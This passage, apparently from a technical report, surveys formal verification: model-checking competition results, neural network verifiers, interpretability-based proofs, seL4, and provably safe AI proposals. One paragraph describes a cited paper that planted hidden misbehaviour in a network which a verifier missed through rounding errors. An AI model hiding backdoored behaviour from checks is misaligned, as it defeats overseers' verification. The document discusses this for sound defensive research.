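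The number of states is the same in each column, but the computation required differs by up to 90 orders of magnitude. Small changes to the question matter just as much. If the bad state is 11…10 instead of 11…11, the counter now reaches it, but only after 2^(n−1) − 1 steps. With 300 bits, bounded search, interpolation and IC3 all fail, because they approach a violation one step at a time and the shortest violation has about 10^90 steps. Decision diagrams with doubling still find the answer after 299 rounds. The computation required depends far more on the system's structure, and whether a method can exploit it, than on the number of states.

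### How the tools do now

Two competitions measure how the same methods perform on thousands of tasks other than the counter, which is a toy example. *Hardware Model Checking Competition 2025 (13th Edition)* (Preiner, Froleyks and Biere, 2025) reports the results of the latest hardware competition, held in October 2025. Each tool had one hour per task on a machine with 16 processor cores and 120 gigabytes of memory. Some tasks describe a circuit bit by bit, and others describe it at the *word level*, using whole numbers and, in one track, memory arrays.

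The 2026 Competition on Software Verification (SV-COMP) was larger, with 36,402 tasks on C programs (Beyer and Strejček, 2026, *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)*). Tools had to determine, for instance, whether a program can reach an error, access memory it shouldn't, or run forever. They had 15 minutes of processor time and 15 gigabytes of memory per task.

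| Tasks | Tool | Proved | Violation found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 330 circuits in bits, safety | rIC3 | 175 (53%) | 99 (30%) | 56 (17%) |
| 264 circuits in bits, liveness | nuXmv | 113 (43%) | 107 (41%) | 44 (17%) |
| 330 circuits at the word level | rIC3 | 170 (52%) | 97 (29%) | 63 (19%) |
| 310 circuits with arrays | Pono | 110 (35%) | 55 (18%) | 145 (47%) |
| 36,402 C programs | UAutomizer | 11,686 (32%) | 4,864 (13%) | 19,852 (55%) |
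| 36,402 C programs | CPAchecker | 13,964 (38%) | 7,668 (21%) | 14,770 (41%) |

The hardware rows show the tool that solved the most tasks in each track, and the last two rows show the tools ranked first and second in the overall SV-COMP ranking for C. In those two rows, "unsolved" includes a few wrong answers and several hundred correct answers whose evidence no checker confirmed.

rIC3, from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, is an implementation of IC3. Most of the leading software tools mix methods. CPAchecker, for example, combines bounded model checking, k-induction, interpolation, property-directed reachability and more than a dozen other techniques.

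The tools don't all fail on the same tasks. In the hardware track with arrays, Pono solved 45 tasks that no other tool solved, and AVR solved seven such tasks. Preiner and colleagues report that 86 of the 594 bit-level tasks and 171 of the 640 word-level tasks remained unsolved by any tool. One tool's timeout is therefore weak evidence that a system has no short proof, as with resolution and the pigeonhole principle.

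### Whether the answers are right

A model checker is a large program and can have bugs. In the bit-level safety track, a proof counted only if the tool supplied a certificate, which is essentially an inductive invariant. A separate program checked each certificate using conditions about single steps, so nobody had to trust the model checker. Nine of the 992 certificates were incorrect. All 274 of rIC3's answers in this track passed. In the liveness track, proofs counted without a certificate. Both tracks required a replayable run for every reported violation, and 23 of those 833 runs were incorrect.

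In the two bit-level tracks combined, solving took 900 hours and checking the certificates took 33. Froleyks, Yu and colleagues, in *Introducing Certificates to the Hardware Model Checking Competition*, likewise found that tools could produce compact certificates that took little computation to check. They also report that the winner that produced certificates outperformed the earlier tools that didn't. However, Froleyks, Yu and Biere (2025) list a task from the 2024 competition that rIC3 solved in 823 seconds, but for which the SAT solver MiniSat needed more than ten hours for a single check of the certificate.

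Software certificates are less developed. SV-COMP has no usable format yet for proofs about memory safety, or about reaching an error in programs with arrays or floating-point numbers. In those categories, a claimed proof counts if it matches the answer the organisers expect. By that standard, UAutomizer gave three wrong proofs and seven false alarms, and CPAchecker gave no wrong proofs and four false alarms. These errors are rare, since each tool solved more than 16,000 tasks. But a developer verifying a new program has no list of expected answers, and so can't tell whether a proof is wrong.

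### Intel's TDX module

One group of SV-COMP tasks comes from the Intel TDX module, software that isolates a customer's virtual machine from the cloud provider that runs it. The module is a natural target for formal verification because a bug in it could expose customers' data. The 2026 competition included 836 of these tasks, up from 146 the year before. According to the detailed results of SV-COMP (2026), the module is safe in 178 of them, and the other 658 contain a violation.

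CPAchecker had the highest score, 71 out of a possible 1,014. Tools earn two points for a proof and one for a violation, and CPAchecker gave no wrong answers on large software systems, so it solved between 36 and 71 of the 836 tasks, or 4% to 8%. A tool that reuses existing verifiers scored 64, and no other tool scored more than 4. Several had large negative scores, because tools lose 16 points for a false alarm and 32 for a wrong proof.

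Tools do much better on Linux device drivers, another kind of industrial code. Of the 2,318 tasks about whether a driver can reach an error, 2,122 are safe and 196 are not. Mopsa scored 3,456 of 4,440 points without a wrong answer, so it proved at least 1,630 of the safe tasks, or 77%.

Code size and difficulty explain only part of this gap. The TDX tasks use a new function that fills a block of memory with arbitrary values. Beyer and Strejček plan to add more tasks that use it to encourage developers to support it, which suggests that many tools don't handle it well yet. Driver tasks have been in the competition for many years, so developers have had time to adapt their tools to them.

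### What the choice of tasks hides

The percentages depend heavily on which tasks the organisers include. SV-COMP's Hardness category makes up 6,789 of the 14,375 tasks about whether a C program can reach an error. CPAchecker scored 8,628 points in this category and UAutomizer scored 664. At two points per proof, that is roughly 4,300 proofs against 330. This gap accounts for most of the difference between the two tools' totals. UAutomizer still won the overall ranking, because SV-COMP adjusts scores so that a category with many tasks doesn't outweigh the others.

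The hardware organisers remove easy tasks. At the word level, they started with 20,532 tasks and dropped 5,412 that every participating tool had solved within ten seconds. They then drew a random sample from the rest, limiting how many tasks could come from the same source. The share of unsolved tasks is therefore higher than it would be for the whole collection.

SV-COMP's task selection biases results in the other direction. Every task comes with an expected answer, so the collection leaves out programs whose correctness nobody has been able to determine. Developers can also run their tools on the public tasks and fix what went wrong before the final run. In 2026 this training phase involved 7.5 million verification runs. The scores thus measure performance on problems that developers have already been able to test their tools on.

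Competition time limits make the tools look weaker than they are in practice. A company that needs a proof can let a tool run for weeks, rewrite the code to make it easier to verify, or supply an invariant, and no competition measures what the tools can prove under those conditions.

The "53% proved" figure therefore doesn't estimate the chance that a model checker can verify a new system, let alone a neural network. The competitions do establish that particular circuits and programs have proofs that a computer can find in minutes. When a separate program has checked the certificate for a system, the selection of tasks doesn't weaken that conclusion, because it concerns only that system.

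### Designed circuits and trained weights

The methods succeed on circuits largely because engineers design circuits with short invariants. A designer who wants only one component at a time to use a shared connection might have the components pass around a token that grants access. "There is exactly one token" is then an invariant, and it is short because a person had to think of it. Interpolation and IC3 often rediscover such invariants.

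Training adjusts a network's weights until its errors on the training data are small. There may be a short reason why the network behaves well on other inputs, but training doesn't require one, and no designer put one there.

Suppose that a network learns to imitate the counter and represents the lowest bit by a number x, where any value below 0.5 stands for 0. If the weights turn x into 0.99x + 0.001 at each step, then "x is between 0 and 0.1" is an inductive invariant, and the proof is as short as for the original counter. If the first weight is 1.01 instead, x starts at 0 and rises past 0.5 after 181 steps. A test of a hundred steps would not distinguish the two networks. Interpolation and IC3 could in principle find the invariant for the first network, but the second has no invariant that keeps x below 0.5.

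Even with a short invariant, each check may take a lot of computation. IC3 works well on hardware partly because a SAT solver can usually handle the formula for a single circuit step in a fraction of a second. A single step of a language model is a complete pass through the network, with billions of multiplications. Deciding whether one such step can lead from a good state to a bad one is already a hard neural network verification problem, and IC3 may need to solve thousands of them.

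Researchers in hardware verification have begun to work on such problems. Dutertre and Könighofer (2026), in *Proceedings of the 26th Conference on Formal Methods in Computer-Aided Design*, report that the conference extended its call for papers that year to include the verification of AI systems. Four of the 70 accepted papers appeared in a session on neural networks.

One model-checking technique can be applied to neural networks without any need to understand the weights. The proof about the lowest bit of the counter holds whatever the other 299 bits do, so a model checker can replace those bits with arbitrary values and verify a much smaller system. Engineers can treat a neural network the same way. Suppose a network controls a robot arm, and a simple circuit cuts the motor's power whenever the safety door is open. To prove that the motor never has power while the door is open, a model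 checker can let the network output anything and examine only the circuit. As with the judge filter, the network's size makes no difference to the proof, but the proof covers only what the circuit can enforce. A proof that the arm picks up the right object would have to analyze the weights, because that behavior depends on the network.

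## Experiments on trained neural networks

To prove a claim that depends on a network's weights, a verifier must bound the network's outputs over a whole region of inputs. Most current tools do this by *branch and bound*, which a reader can follow by hand on a network with two neurons.

### Branch and bound by hand

The function f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with x between −1 and 1, equals |x|, so it never exceeds 1. The simplest way to bound it is to pass ranges from layer to layer. Both x and −x lie between −1 and 1, so each ReLU returns a value between 0 and 1, and the sum lies between 0 and 2. This *interval bound* is sound but too loose, because the method bounds each neuron separately and the two are never active together.

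When the bound on a region is too loose, branch and bound splits the region. For x from 0 to 1, the first ReLU returns at most 1 and the second returns 0, so the output is at most 1. The same bound holds for x from −1 to 0, with the neurons swapped. The two halves cover every input, so the output never exceeds 1.

A verifier keeps splitting until it has proved the claim for every piece or found an input that violates it. In a ReLU network, it can split on whether a neuron is active. Once it has fixed the state of every neuron on a piece, it can compute the exact maximum there. The method is therefore complete, but each unstable neuron can double the number of pieces. Suppose a network adds up f for 30 separate inputs. Its true maximum is 30, but the interval bound is 60. The bound falls to 30 only after the verifier has split every input at 0, which produces 2^30 pieces, or about a billion.

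*Linear relaxation* avoids this by bounding each neuron with a straight line instead of a constant. If a ReLU's input z lies between −1 and 1, its output is at most (z + 1)/2. The two neurons in f are then at most (x + 1)/2 and (−x + 1)/2. When we add these, x cancels and leaves a bound of 1. For the network with 30 inputs, the same calculation gives 30 without any splits.

Other networks still need splits. Let g(x) = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 1/2) on the same range, and suppose we want to prove that it never exceeds 0.6. Its maximum is 1/2, at x = 1/2. The first neuron is again at most (x + 1)/2. The second has a minus sign, so we need a line below it, and λ(x − 1/2) works for any slope λ from 0 to 1. The best slope is 1/4, which gives a bound of 3/4, so the proof fails. If we split at 0, both neurons return 0 on the left. On the right, the first neuron returns x, and a slope of 1/2 for the second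 gives a bound of 1/2, which is below 0.6.

*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) describes how the leading tool, α,β-CROWN, optimises a slope for every neuron and bounds thousands of pieces at once on a graphics processor (GPU). *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues) added a step that discards parts of the region that a bound has already verified. For g, a slope of 0 gives the bound (x + 1)/2, which exceeds 0.6 only if x is greater than 0.2, so the verifier can discard all smaller x. The first neuron is always active on the rest, so the proof succeeds without a split.

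### Aircraft that must not collide

Research on verifying practical networks started with ACAS Xu, a family of 45 networks that advise an aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has 300 neurons in six layers. Five inputs describe the positions and speeds of two aircraft, and five outputs score the possible advisories, such as "strong left" or "clear of conflict". One property to verify is that, over a continuous range of distances, angles and speeds, the network does not advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

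Katz, Barrett and colleagues checked such properties in 2017 with Reluplex, which extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programming. Reluplex treats a neuron's input and output as separate variables and at first ignores the rule that links them. It then adjusts the values that break this rule, one neuron at a time, and considers a neuron's active and inactive cases separately only if these repairs keep failing.

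Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the original ACAS Xu checks took between seconds and days, and that some never finished. In 2025, three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu tasks with a limit of 116 seconds per task. They proved 139 of the safety claims and found violations of the other 47, about a quarter.

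### VNN-COMP

Researchers have compared verifiers at VNN-COMP every year since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes the most recent round, in Lisbon, which again used standard file formats and Amazon's cloud computers. In the 2025 round, seven tools competed on 25 benchmarks, each a set of related tasks. The time limits in a benchmark could total at most six hours, so limits for single tasks ranged from 20 seconds for small text classifiers to eight minutes for traffic signs.

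α,β-CROWN won, as it had every year since 2021. It solved 2,575 of the 2,699 tasks in the main track, or 95%. But 1,080 of those tasks concern two text classifiers with about 4,000 parameters each. Its results vary a lot between benchmarks:

| Networks | Parameters | Tasks | Proved | Violation found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 | 433 | 647 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
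| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 125 | 0 | 75 (38%) |
| Image classifiers, 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 100 | 29 | 71 (36%) |
| Image classifiers, 200 classes | 3.6 million | 200 | 137 | 38 | 25 (13%) |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 17 | 1 | 0 |

Verifiers had less trouble with VGG-16, the largest network, than with transformers that have a two-thousandth of its parameters, partly because of the choice of tasks. Some of the VGG-16 tasks change only a single pixel, while the transformer benchmark excludes every task that a simpler method could already verify. It also excludes images that a standard attack could get the network to misclassify, which is why the transformer row has no violations.

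The number of unstable neurons also affects how hard a network is to verify, so two networks that compute the same function can differ greatly in difficulty. Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen contributed a benchmark made with Relusplitter, a program that adds unstable neurons to a network without changing the function it computes. α,β-CROWN solved 78% of the tasks in this benchmark, although the original networks, which include ACAS Xu, came from earlier competitions.

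Three tools solved all 100 networks that encode 3SAT puzzles with up to 100 variables each. The NP-completeness proof uses the same construction.

### When tools disagree

If one tool reports a proof and another reports a violation, the organisers ask for the input that causes the violation and run the network on it. Tools don't have to supply a certificate for a proof, although the bit-level safety track of the hardware competition requires one. Kaulen and colleagues say they would like to require certificates in the long run.

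Each of the 50 tasks in the SoundnessBench benchmark contains a violation that common search methods have trouble finding, so any claimed proof is wrong. α,β-CROWN found all 50 violations. NeuralSAT, which came second overall, found 30 and claimed 12 false proofs. CORA found none and claimed 18 false proofs. The α,β-CROWN team designed the benchmark, so the tool's perfect score is weaker evidence than the other tools' errors.

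On the image classifiers with 100 classes, NNV claimed proofs for 190 of 200 tasks. α,β-CROWN found violations in 29 of the same 200, so at least 19 of NNV's claims were wrong. NNV's developers say that one of its methods scales to larger networks but gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain the errors.

### More processors

Verifying a network usually takes far more memory than running it. Vorobyov and Ilyushin tried to ease this memory demand by splitting the work between two GPUs, using techniques for training large models.

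The first method splits every matrix multiplication evenly between two GPUs. This cut the peak memory per GPU from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes for a network with one very wide layer. But in deeper networks, the method has to use interval bounds for some neurons, and the errors build up. The bounds were off by up to 5.6 with four layers and by up to 792 with six, which is too loose to prove most claims of interest.

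Their other method stores half of the weights on each GPU and assembles one layer at a time. The bounds are bit-for-bit identical to those from a single GPU, and wide networks need 34–39% less peak memory. But this saving disappears during branch and bound, because the verifier stores slopes for each neuron in every piece it is working on. On a small digit classifier, the weights took up 1.5 megabytes and the slopes about 1.5 gigabytes. Vorobyov and Ilyushin say the next step is to split the slopes.

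Extra processors would help with large networks, but the number of pieces grows too fast for them to be enough. If each unstable neuron doubles the work, a thousand times as many processors can handle only about ten more neurons.

### Networks in a control loop

A controller's decisions affect its later inputs, so a verifier has to analyze the network and the physical system together. It starts with a set of possible states, bounds the network's outputs on that set, computes which states the physical system can reach next, and repeats. Each round overestimates the set of reachable states somewhat, and the next round starts from that overestimate.

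*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compares four tools on 12 systems controlled by neural networks. In one, a network with five layers of 20 neurons controls a car's speed, and the car in front suddenly slows down. Each tool proved, in about three seconds or less, that the car keeps a safe distance for the next five seconds.

A drone with 12 state variables was harder to verify. Its controller has three layers of 64 neurons and should bring the drone to a set altitude within five seconds. CORA took 33 seconds to prove that it does. CROWN-Reach split the starting states into 1,024 boxes and took almost an hour. JuliaReach succeeded only when the ranges of starting positions and speeds were a hundred times narrower.

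No tool in the competition proved that a docking spacecraft stays below its speed limit for 40 seconds. Simulations suggest that it does, but the sets of reachable states grow too fast for the tools to prove it. JuliaReach found a proof after halving the range of starting speeds. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the speed limit, which depends nonlinearly on distance. No controller in the competition has more than a thousand neurons, and the tools solved essentially the same problems as in 2025.

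In one case, two networks of the same size steer a robot around an obstacle. One was trained on single points, as is usual, and the other on whole sets of states. CORA needed 412 seconds to verify the first and 2.3 seconds to verify the second. Developers can therefore make a network easier to verify by changing how they train it.

### Large networks and strong claims

The largest network in these competitions is VGG-16, but the claims about it concern small changes to particular images. Such claims can still cover an enormous number of inputs. In the transformer benchmark, each of an image's 3,072 colour values may go up or down by one brightness level out of 255. This allows up to 3^3,072 (more than 10^1,465) different images, and α,β-CROWN proved within 100 seconds that the network classifies all of them correctly. But there are about 10^7,398 images of that size, so the proof covers only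 a tiny fraction of them.

The strongest claims concern networks with only 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. The cersyve benchmark combines a small controller, a mathematical model of the system it controls and a second network that marks some states as safe. The verifier must prove that every marked state satisfies the safety rules and that the system never moves from a marked state to an unmarked one. These are conditions for an inductive invariant, like those that model checkers find for circuits, so a proof covers runs of any length that start in a marked state. α,β-CROWN proved 6 of the 12 claims and found violations of the others.

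GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, more than a thousand times as many as VGG-16 and over two million times as many as the largest network in the transformer benchmark. Developers rarely publish the sizes of newer language models. Text has no close counterpart to a small change in brightness, because replacing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

In the VNN-COMP text classifiers, a language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a small network then classifies the list, for example as a question about whether the user is talking to a machine. The designers took a sentence, generated variants with the same meaning, and drew the smallest box around their lists of numbers. The verifier checks the small network on the whole box. A successful proof doesn't cover the language model, and a new paraphrase may fall outside the box. α,β-CROWN found violations in 647 of the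 1,080 boxes, so most of the properties being checked were false.

### Proofs about real numbers, programs with rounding

Many verifiers analyse a network as a function on real numbers and ignore rounding. For example, over the real numbers, a network that computes ReLU(x + 16,777,216) − 16,777,216 returns x for every x from 1 to 2, so we can prove that its output is at least 1. But 32-bit floating-point arithmetic rounds 16,777,217 to 16,777,216, so the program returns 0 when x = 1.

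The result can also depend on the order of additions. If a program using 32-bit floating-point numbers adds 1 to 16,777,216 twice, the total doesn't change, but if it adds the two ones first, the total is 16,777,218. Different processors add numbers in different orders, so the same network can give different outputs on different machines.

Kaulen and colleagues first encountered this problem in 2025. Some inputs violated a property on the machine that found them but not on the machine that checked them. The organisers therefore scored the competition twice, once strictly and once allowing a difference of one millionth. One tool's count of wrong answers rose from 55 under the strict rule to 437 with the tolerance. Under the strict rule, tools earned points for the false proofs on SoundnessBench.

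An attacker can also exploit rounding deliberately. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021), Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues built a network with hidden misbehaviour that a supposedly complete verifier missed because of its own rounding errors.

Verifiers can guard against their own rounding errors by always rounding upper bounds up and lower bounds down, as the tool PyRAT does. A proof can also cover the deployed program if it leaves a margin for rounding. If the proven output stays 0.1 above the danger level and rounding can change it by at most 0.001, the program's output also stays above that level. Quantised networks that use whole-number arithmetic avoid the rounding problem because a verifier can model every bit exactly.

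For controllers, the model of the physical system can cause a similar mismatch. Three ARCH-COMP tools proved that a controller brings a pendulum into its safe range in time, but the fourth, immrax, found a violation. All four results can be correct for the systems analysed, because immrax models the controller as adjusting its output continuously, while the other tools model it as doing so twenty times a second.

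### Proofs that use an explanation of the network

Branch and bound treats the weights as arbitrary numbers. Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* try to work out what algorithm a network has learned, and a proof could follow that algorithm instead of splitting cases blindly. To test this idea, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 small transformers to return the largest of a few numbers and proved lower bounds on how often each one is right. Each bound accounts for all possible inputs, but allows the transformer to be wrong on some of them.

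Most of the work uses four numbers from 0 to 63, which gives 64^4, or about 17 million, possible inputs. A computer can try them all, which gives the exact accuracy for comparison. The networks have learned to attend mainly to the largest number and to copy whatever they attend to. A proof can use this by calculating the most attention the other numbers could draw away. It then has to cover only about three numbers at a time, which reduces the cases from 64^4 to around 64^3, or 262,000.

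Gross and colleagues wrote 102 such proof strategies. Shorter proofs generally gave weaker guarantees. For example, a strategy might replace a 64 × 64 table of attention scores with the rule "larger numbers get higher scores" and a bound on how far the table departs from that rule. This saves computation, but the proof has to assume that every departure does as much harm as possible. Among proofs of similar length, those based on a more accurate explanation gave stronger guarantees.

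The researchers name structureless noise as the main obstacle. After they subtract the part of the weights they can explain, the rest looks random. Random errors mostly cancel, but a proof can't depend on that unless someone has checked it. If 10,000 errors of size 1 have random signs, their sum is typically around 100, but a worst-case bound has to allow for 10,000. In a deep network, this looseness compounds from layer to layer. If each of ten layers made the bound 100 times too loose, the final bound would be too loose by a factor of 10^20.

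*Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects. Its proofs ran three times as fast as trying all 14,400 inputs, and guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks. The researchers could not derive any useful guarantee from earlier published explanations of these networks, although those explanations had looked plausible. A proof is therefore a demanding test of an explanation, even when every input could be checked directly. Nobody has published a compact proof for a network anywhere near the size of a language model.

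### What clean tests can guarantee

Random testing works on a network of any size. If a network fails on a fraction p of inputs, it passes n independent random tests with probability (1 − p)^n, which drops below 5% once p exceeds about 3/n. So after n tests without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/n. This bound is 0.3% after a thousand tests and 0.0003% after a million.

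This bound holds only for inputs drawn from the same distribution as the tests. An attacker doesn't choose prompts at random, and ordinary users may ask about things that the testers left out. If a system answers a billion prompts a day, a bound of three in a million still allows 3,000 failures a day. To show that a system fails at most once in a billion uses, testers need three billion tests without a failure.

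The VNN-COMP entry SobolBox shows that a low failure rate is far from a proof. SobolBox samples a network's inputs, follows the most extreme outputs it finds, and reports a claim as proved if it finds no violation. It reported 795 of the 1,080 text classifier claims as proved. But α,β-CROWN found violations of 647 claims, so at most 433 can be true, and at least 362 of those SobolBox reported as proved were false. SobolBox's developer describes these verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound". The violations may well occupy a tiny part of each box, in which case a claim that the failure rate is low would have been correct.

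### Heuristic estimates

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group, hopes to find a method between proof and sampling. *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) sets out the idea. A *heuristic estimator* would calculate a network's likely behaviour from its weights, treating quantities as independent unless someone points out a connection. For the 10,000 random-looking errors, it would estimate a total of about 100 instead of 10,000.

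Mathematicians already reason like this about Goldbach's conjecture. Near 10^19, about one number in 44 is prime. If primes were scattered at random, an even number of that size would on average be the sum of two primes in more than 10^15 ways, so the chance that it is not the sum of two primes at all is negligible. This is a strong reason to believe the conjecture, but some unknown pattern in the primes could still make it false.

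A trained network could contain such a pattern, especially if somebody planted it there. Anyone who uses a heuristic estimate therefore needs some assurance that unusual behaviour always has an explanation they can find and check. *A computational no-coincidence principle* (Neyman, 2025) turns this into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits, which map strings of 3n bits to strings of 3n bits so that no two inputs share an output. In a random circuit, about 2^n of the inputs that end in n zeros also produce outputs that end in n zeros. A circuit with no such inputs would be an extraordinary coincidence unless its structure explained their absence. The conjecture is that there is a fast checker that accepts at least one short explanation for every circuit with no such inputs, but accepts no explanation for 99% of random circuits.

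If NP equals coNP, the conjecture is true, because each of the special circuits then has a short proof. It could also be true if NP and coNP differ, because it allows the checker to be wrong about a few circuits. Nobody has proved the conjecture, and it would guarantee only that an explanation exists, not that anyone can find it.

Experiments have produced modest results so far. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tests methods for estimating how often transformers with one to four layers produce particular rare tokens, with probabilities between about one in a billion and one in 100,000. One method fitted a distribution to the network's internal values and extrapolated it. Another searched for inputs that cause the rare output, then adjusted the estimate to account for the search. Both did better than plain sampling with the same computing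 budget, but the search, which relies less on the network's internals, did best.

In January 2026, ARC published AlgZoo, a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters that perform simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. ARC considers a network understood if an estimate calculated from its weights can match the accuracy of sampling for the same amount of computation. The largest network its researchers believe they more or less understand has 32 parameters. They have put considerable effort into understanding one with 432 parameters, without success.

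## Systems verified in full, and proposals to build AI for proof

The verifiers in the previous section start with a finished network and search for a proof about it. Engineers have achieved much stronger results by designing a system and its proof together. The best-known example is seL4, a *kernel*, the part of an operating system that has full control of the hardware. Several researchers have proposed building AI systems in a similar way.

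### The seL4 kernel

No other software can protect a computer from a bug in its kernel. seL4 is a *microkernel*, so it handles only basics such as memory protection, processor time and access rights, and leaves file systems and most device drivers to ordinary programs. An Australian team finished the main proof in July 2009, when the kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. *seL4: Formal Verification of an Operating-System Kernel* (Klein et al., 2010) describes what the team proved and how much work it took.

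The proof covers 7,500 lines of C and establishes *functional correctness*, meaning that the code always behaves as its specification requires, so the kernel never crashes, never gets stuck in a call and never writes outside an array. The team wrote the argument, and the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL checked every step. The proof uses general statements about lists, sets and memory addresses, so it doesn't have to enumerate the possible contents of memory.

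### Refinement

The team described the kernel at three levels of detail. The scheduler, which decides what runs next, is a good example. (A *thread* is one running strand of a program.)

1. The abstract specification lets the scheduler pick any thread that is ready to run, or an idle thread.
2. The executable specification fixes a rule: take the ready threads with the highest priority in turn.
3. The C code implements this rule with linked lists and pointers.

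A detailed system *refines* an abstract one if the abstract one allows everything the detailed one does. To prove refinement, the team chose a relation R between detailed and abstract states, such as "the linked lists contain exactly the threads in the abstract set". They then showed that from any two related states, every step of the detailed system has a matching abstract step that leads to related states again. If the starting states are also related, every run of the detailed system, however long, matches an abstract run.

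In a simplified case, threads A and B have high priority and thread C has low priority. The scheduler's C code picks A and moves it to the back of its list. The abstract scheduler could also have picked A, and the lists still contain all three threads, so R still holds. If a bug dropped A from its list, R would fail after this step, and so would the proof.

Klein and colleagues proved that the executable specification refines the abstract one and that the C code refines the executable one. The C code therefore refines the abstract specification, so anyone who wants to know whether every kernel call terminates can study that specification instead of the code.

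Refinement doesn't necessarily preserve secrecy. The abstract scheduler may pick A or B, so code can pick A when a secret bit is 1 and B when it is 0 and still be a valid refinement. Another program can then learn the secret by watching the order. The team later proved confidentiality separately.

The proof uses a deliberately crude model of ordinary programs, in which they may change any memory they have access to, at any time and in any way. It therefore covers buggy and malicious programs, and it would also cover a program that runs a neural network, whatever the weights.

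### The cost of the proof

Designing, writing and testing the seL4 kernel and its specifications took about 2.5 person-years. The proof took another 20 person-years, with 9 spent on reusable tools and 11 on work specific to seL4. The proof is 200,000 lines long, or about 27 lines for each verified line of C. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, estimates that it would fill 3,500 printed pages. In the first refinement stage, 80% of the effort went into finding and proving invariants.

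Checking the C code against the executable specification revealed 160 bugs. Testing, early use and automated code analysis found only 16 of these. The team had already made about 500 changes to the two specifications, around half because of design faults such as missing checks on user input.

Later changes can require a lot of proof work. Adding a call that combines several existing ones took a day to program and less than a week to verify. But one optimisation that affected under 5% of the code broke important invariants, and repairing the proof took a person-year. Such repairs matter for AI systems because their developers may release new versions every few months.

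In *seL4*, Heiser (2026) reports that the proofs now exceed a million lines and that verification effort grows with the square of the specification's length. A specification ten times as long takes about a hundred times the effort. Splitting it into ten independent modules could reduce that to ten times the effort, but a microkernel's functions depend on each other too much to be split this way.

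The software that runs on the kernel is easier to divide. LionsOS, an operating system built on seL4, consists mostly of components with fewer than 500 lines each. Because seL4 prevents the components from interfering with each other, engineers can verify each one separately. Heiser expects this work to finish in 2027. Melo and colleagues' proposal to build aligned systems from proved parts depends on the same kind of isolation, and on knowing what each part must guarantee.

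### What the proof assumes

The 2009 proof assumed that several things outside it were correct. The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists those that remain:

| Part of the system | 2009 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| C compiler | Assumed correct | Checked by a separate tool on some processors |
| Assembly code | Assumed correct | Still assumed correct (about 340 lines on Arm) |
| Boot code | Assumed correct | Still assumed correct (about 1,200 lines) |
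| Hardware | Assumed correct | Still assumed correct |
| Leaks through timing | Not covered | Not covered |
| Several processor cores | Not covered | In progress |

To remove the compiler from this list, the team built a tool that proves the compiled program behaves as the C code does. Heiser (2021), in *seL4 on RISC-V Verified to Binary Code*, announced such a proof for RISC-V processors, but the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* lists this property only for one older Arm board. Which properties of seL4 have been verified therefore depends on the machine. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* reports two further proofs, one of confidentiality on 64-bit Arm processors and one of functional correctness on RISC-V for a version that limits each task's processor time.

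According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*, nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the verified code since 2009. Over the same period, people found small defects in every class of unverified code, including the boot code. Release 17.0.0 of the kernel fixed problems in code outside the proofs, some of which the AI company Anthropic had reported. The project reports this record itself, but the code has been public since 2014, so outsiders have had years to look for defects that contradict it.

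### Proposals for provably safe AI

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in *Provably safe systems* (2023) that people should run powerful AI only on hardware and software that provably meets human requirements. Their examples include computers that nobody can log into without the right credentials, chips that work only in a certain place or for a limited time, and DNA synthesisers that cannot make certain pathogens. They expect AI to write most of the proofs, which simple programs can then check.

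In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues describe a more general framework with three parts. A *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* defines which outcomes in that model are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a checkable proof that the AI system meets the specification in the world model. The guarantee may bound the probability of a bad outcome rather than rule it out.

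Suppose an AI system sets the doses for an insulin pump. Too much insulin makes blood glucose dangerously low, so the specification is that glucose never falls below 4 millimoles per litre. A very simple world model might assume that each unit of insulin lowers glucose by between 1 and 3, that nothing else lowers it, that earlier doses have worn off and that the sensor is accurate to within 0.5. Developers could then prove the specification in any of three places:

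- **The network.** They prove that its dose is safe for every possible series of sensor readings. This is the task of network verifiers, which have succeeded mainly with small controllers.
- **A program that the network writes.** The network studies patients' data and writes a short dosing program, and the developers verify only that program. The network can be of any size, because it isn't part of the pump.
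- **A checker on the network's outputs.** The network proposes a dose of d units, and the checker allows it only if the reading minus 0.5 minus 3d is at least 4. Otherwise the pump gives nothing. At a reading of 10, the checker allows at most 1.83 units.

The checker works like the judge filter, so its proof doesn't depend on the network. The proof takes only one line because a simple formula determines whether a dose is safe. If the network's output were a 10,000-line program, the checker would have to verify that program, and nobody would know what formula to use if the output were advice to a government.

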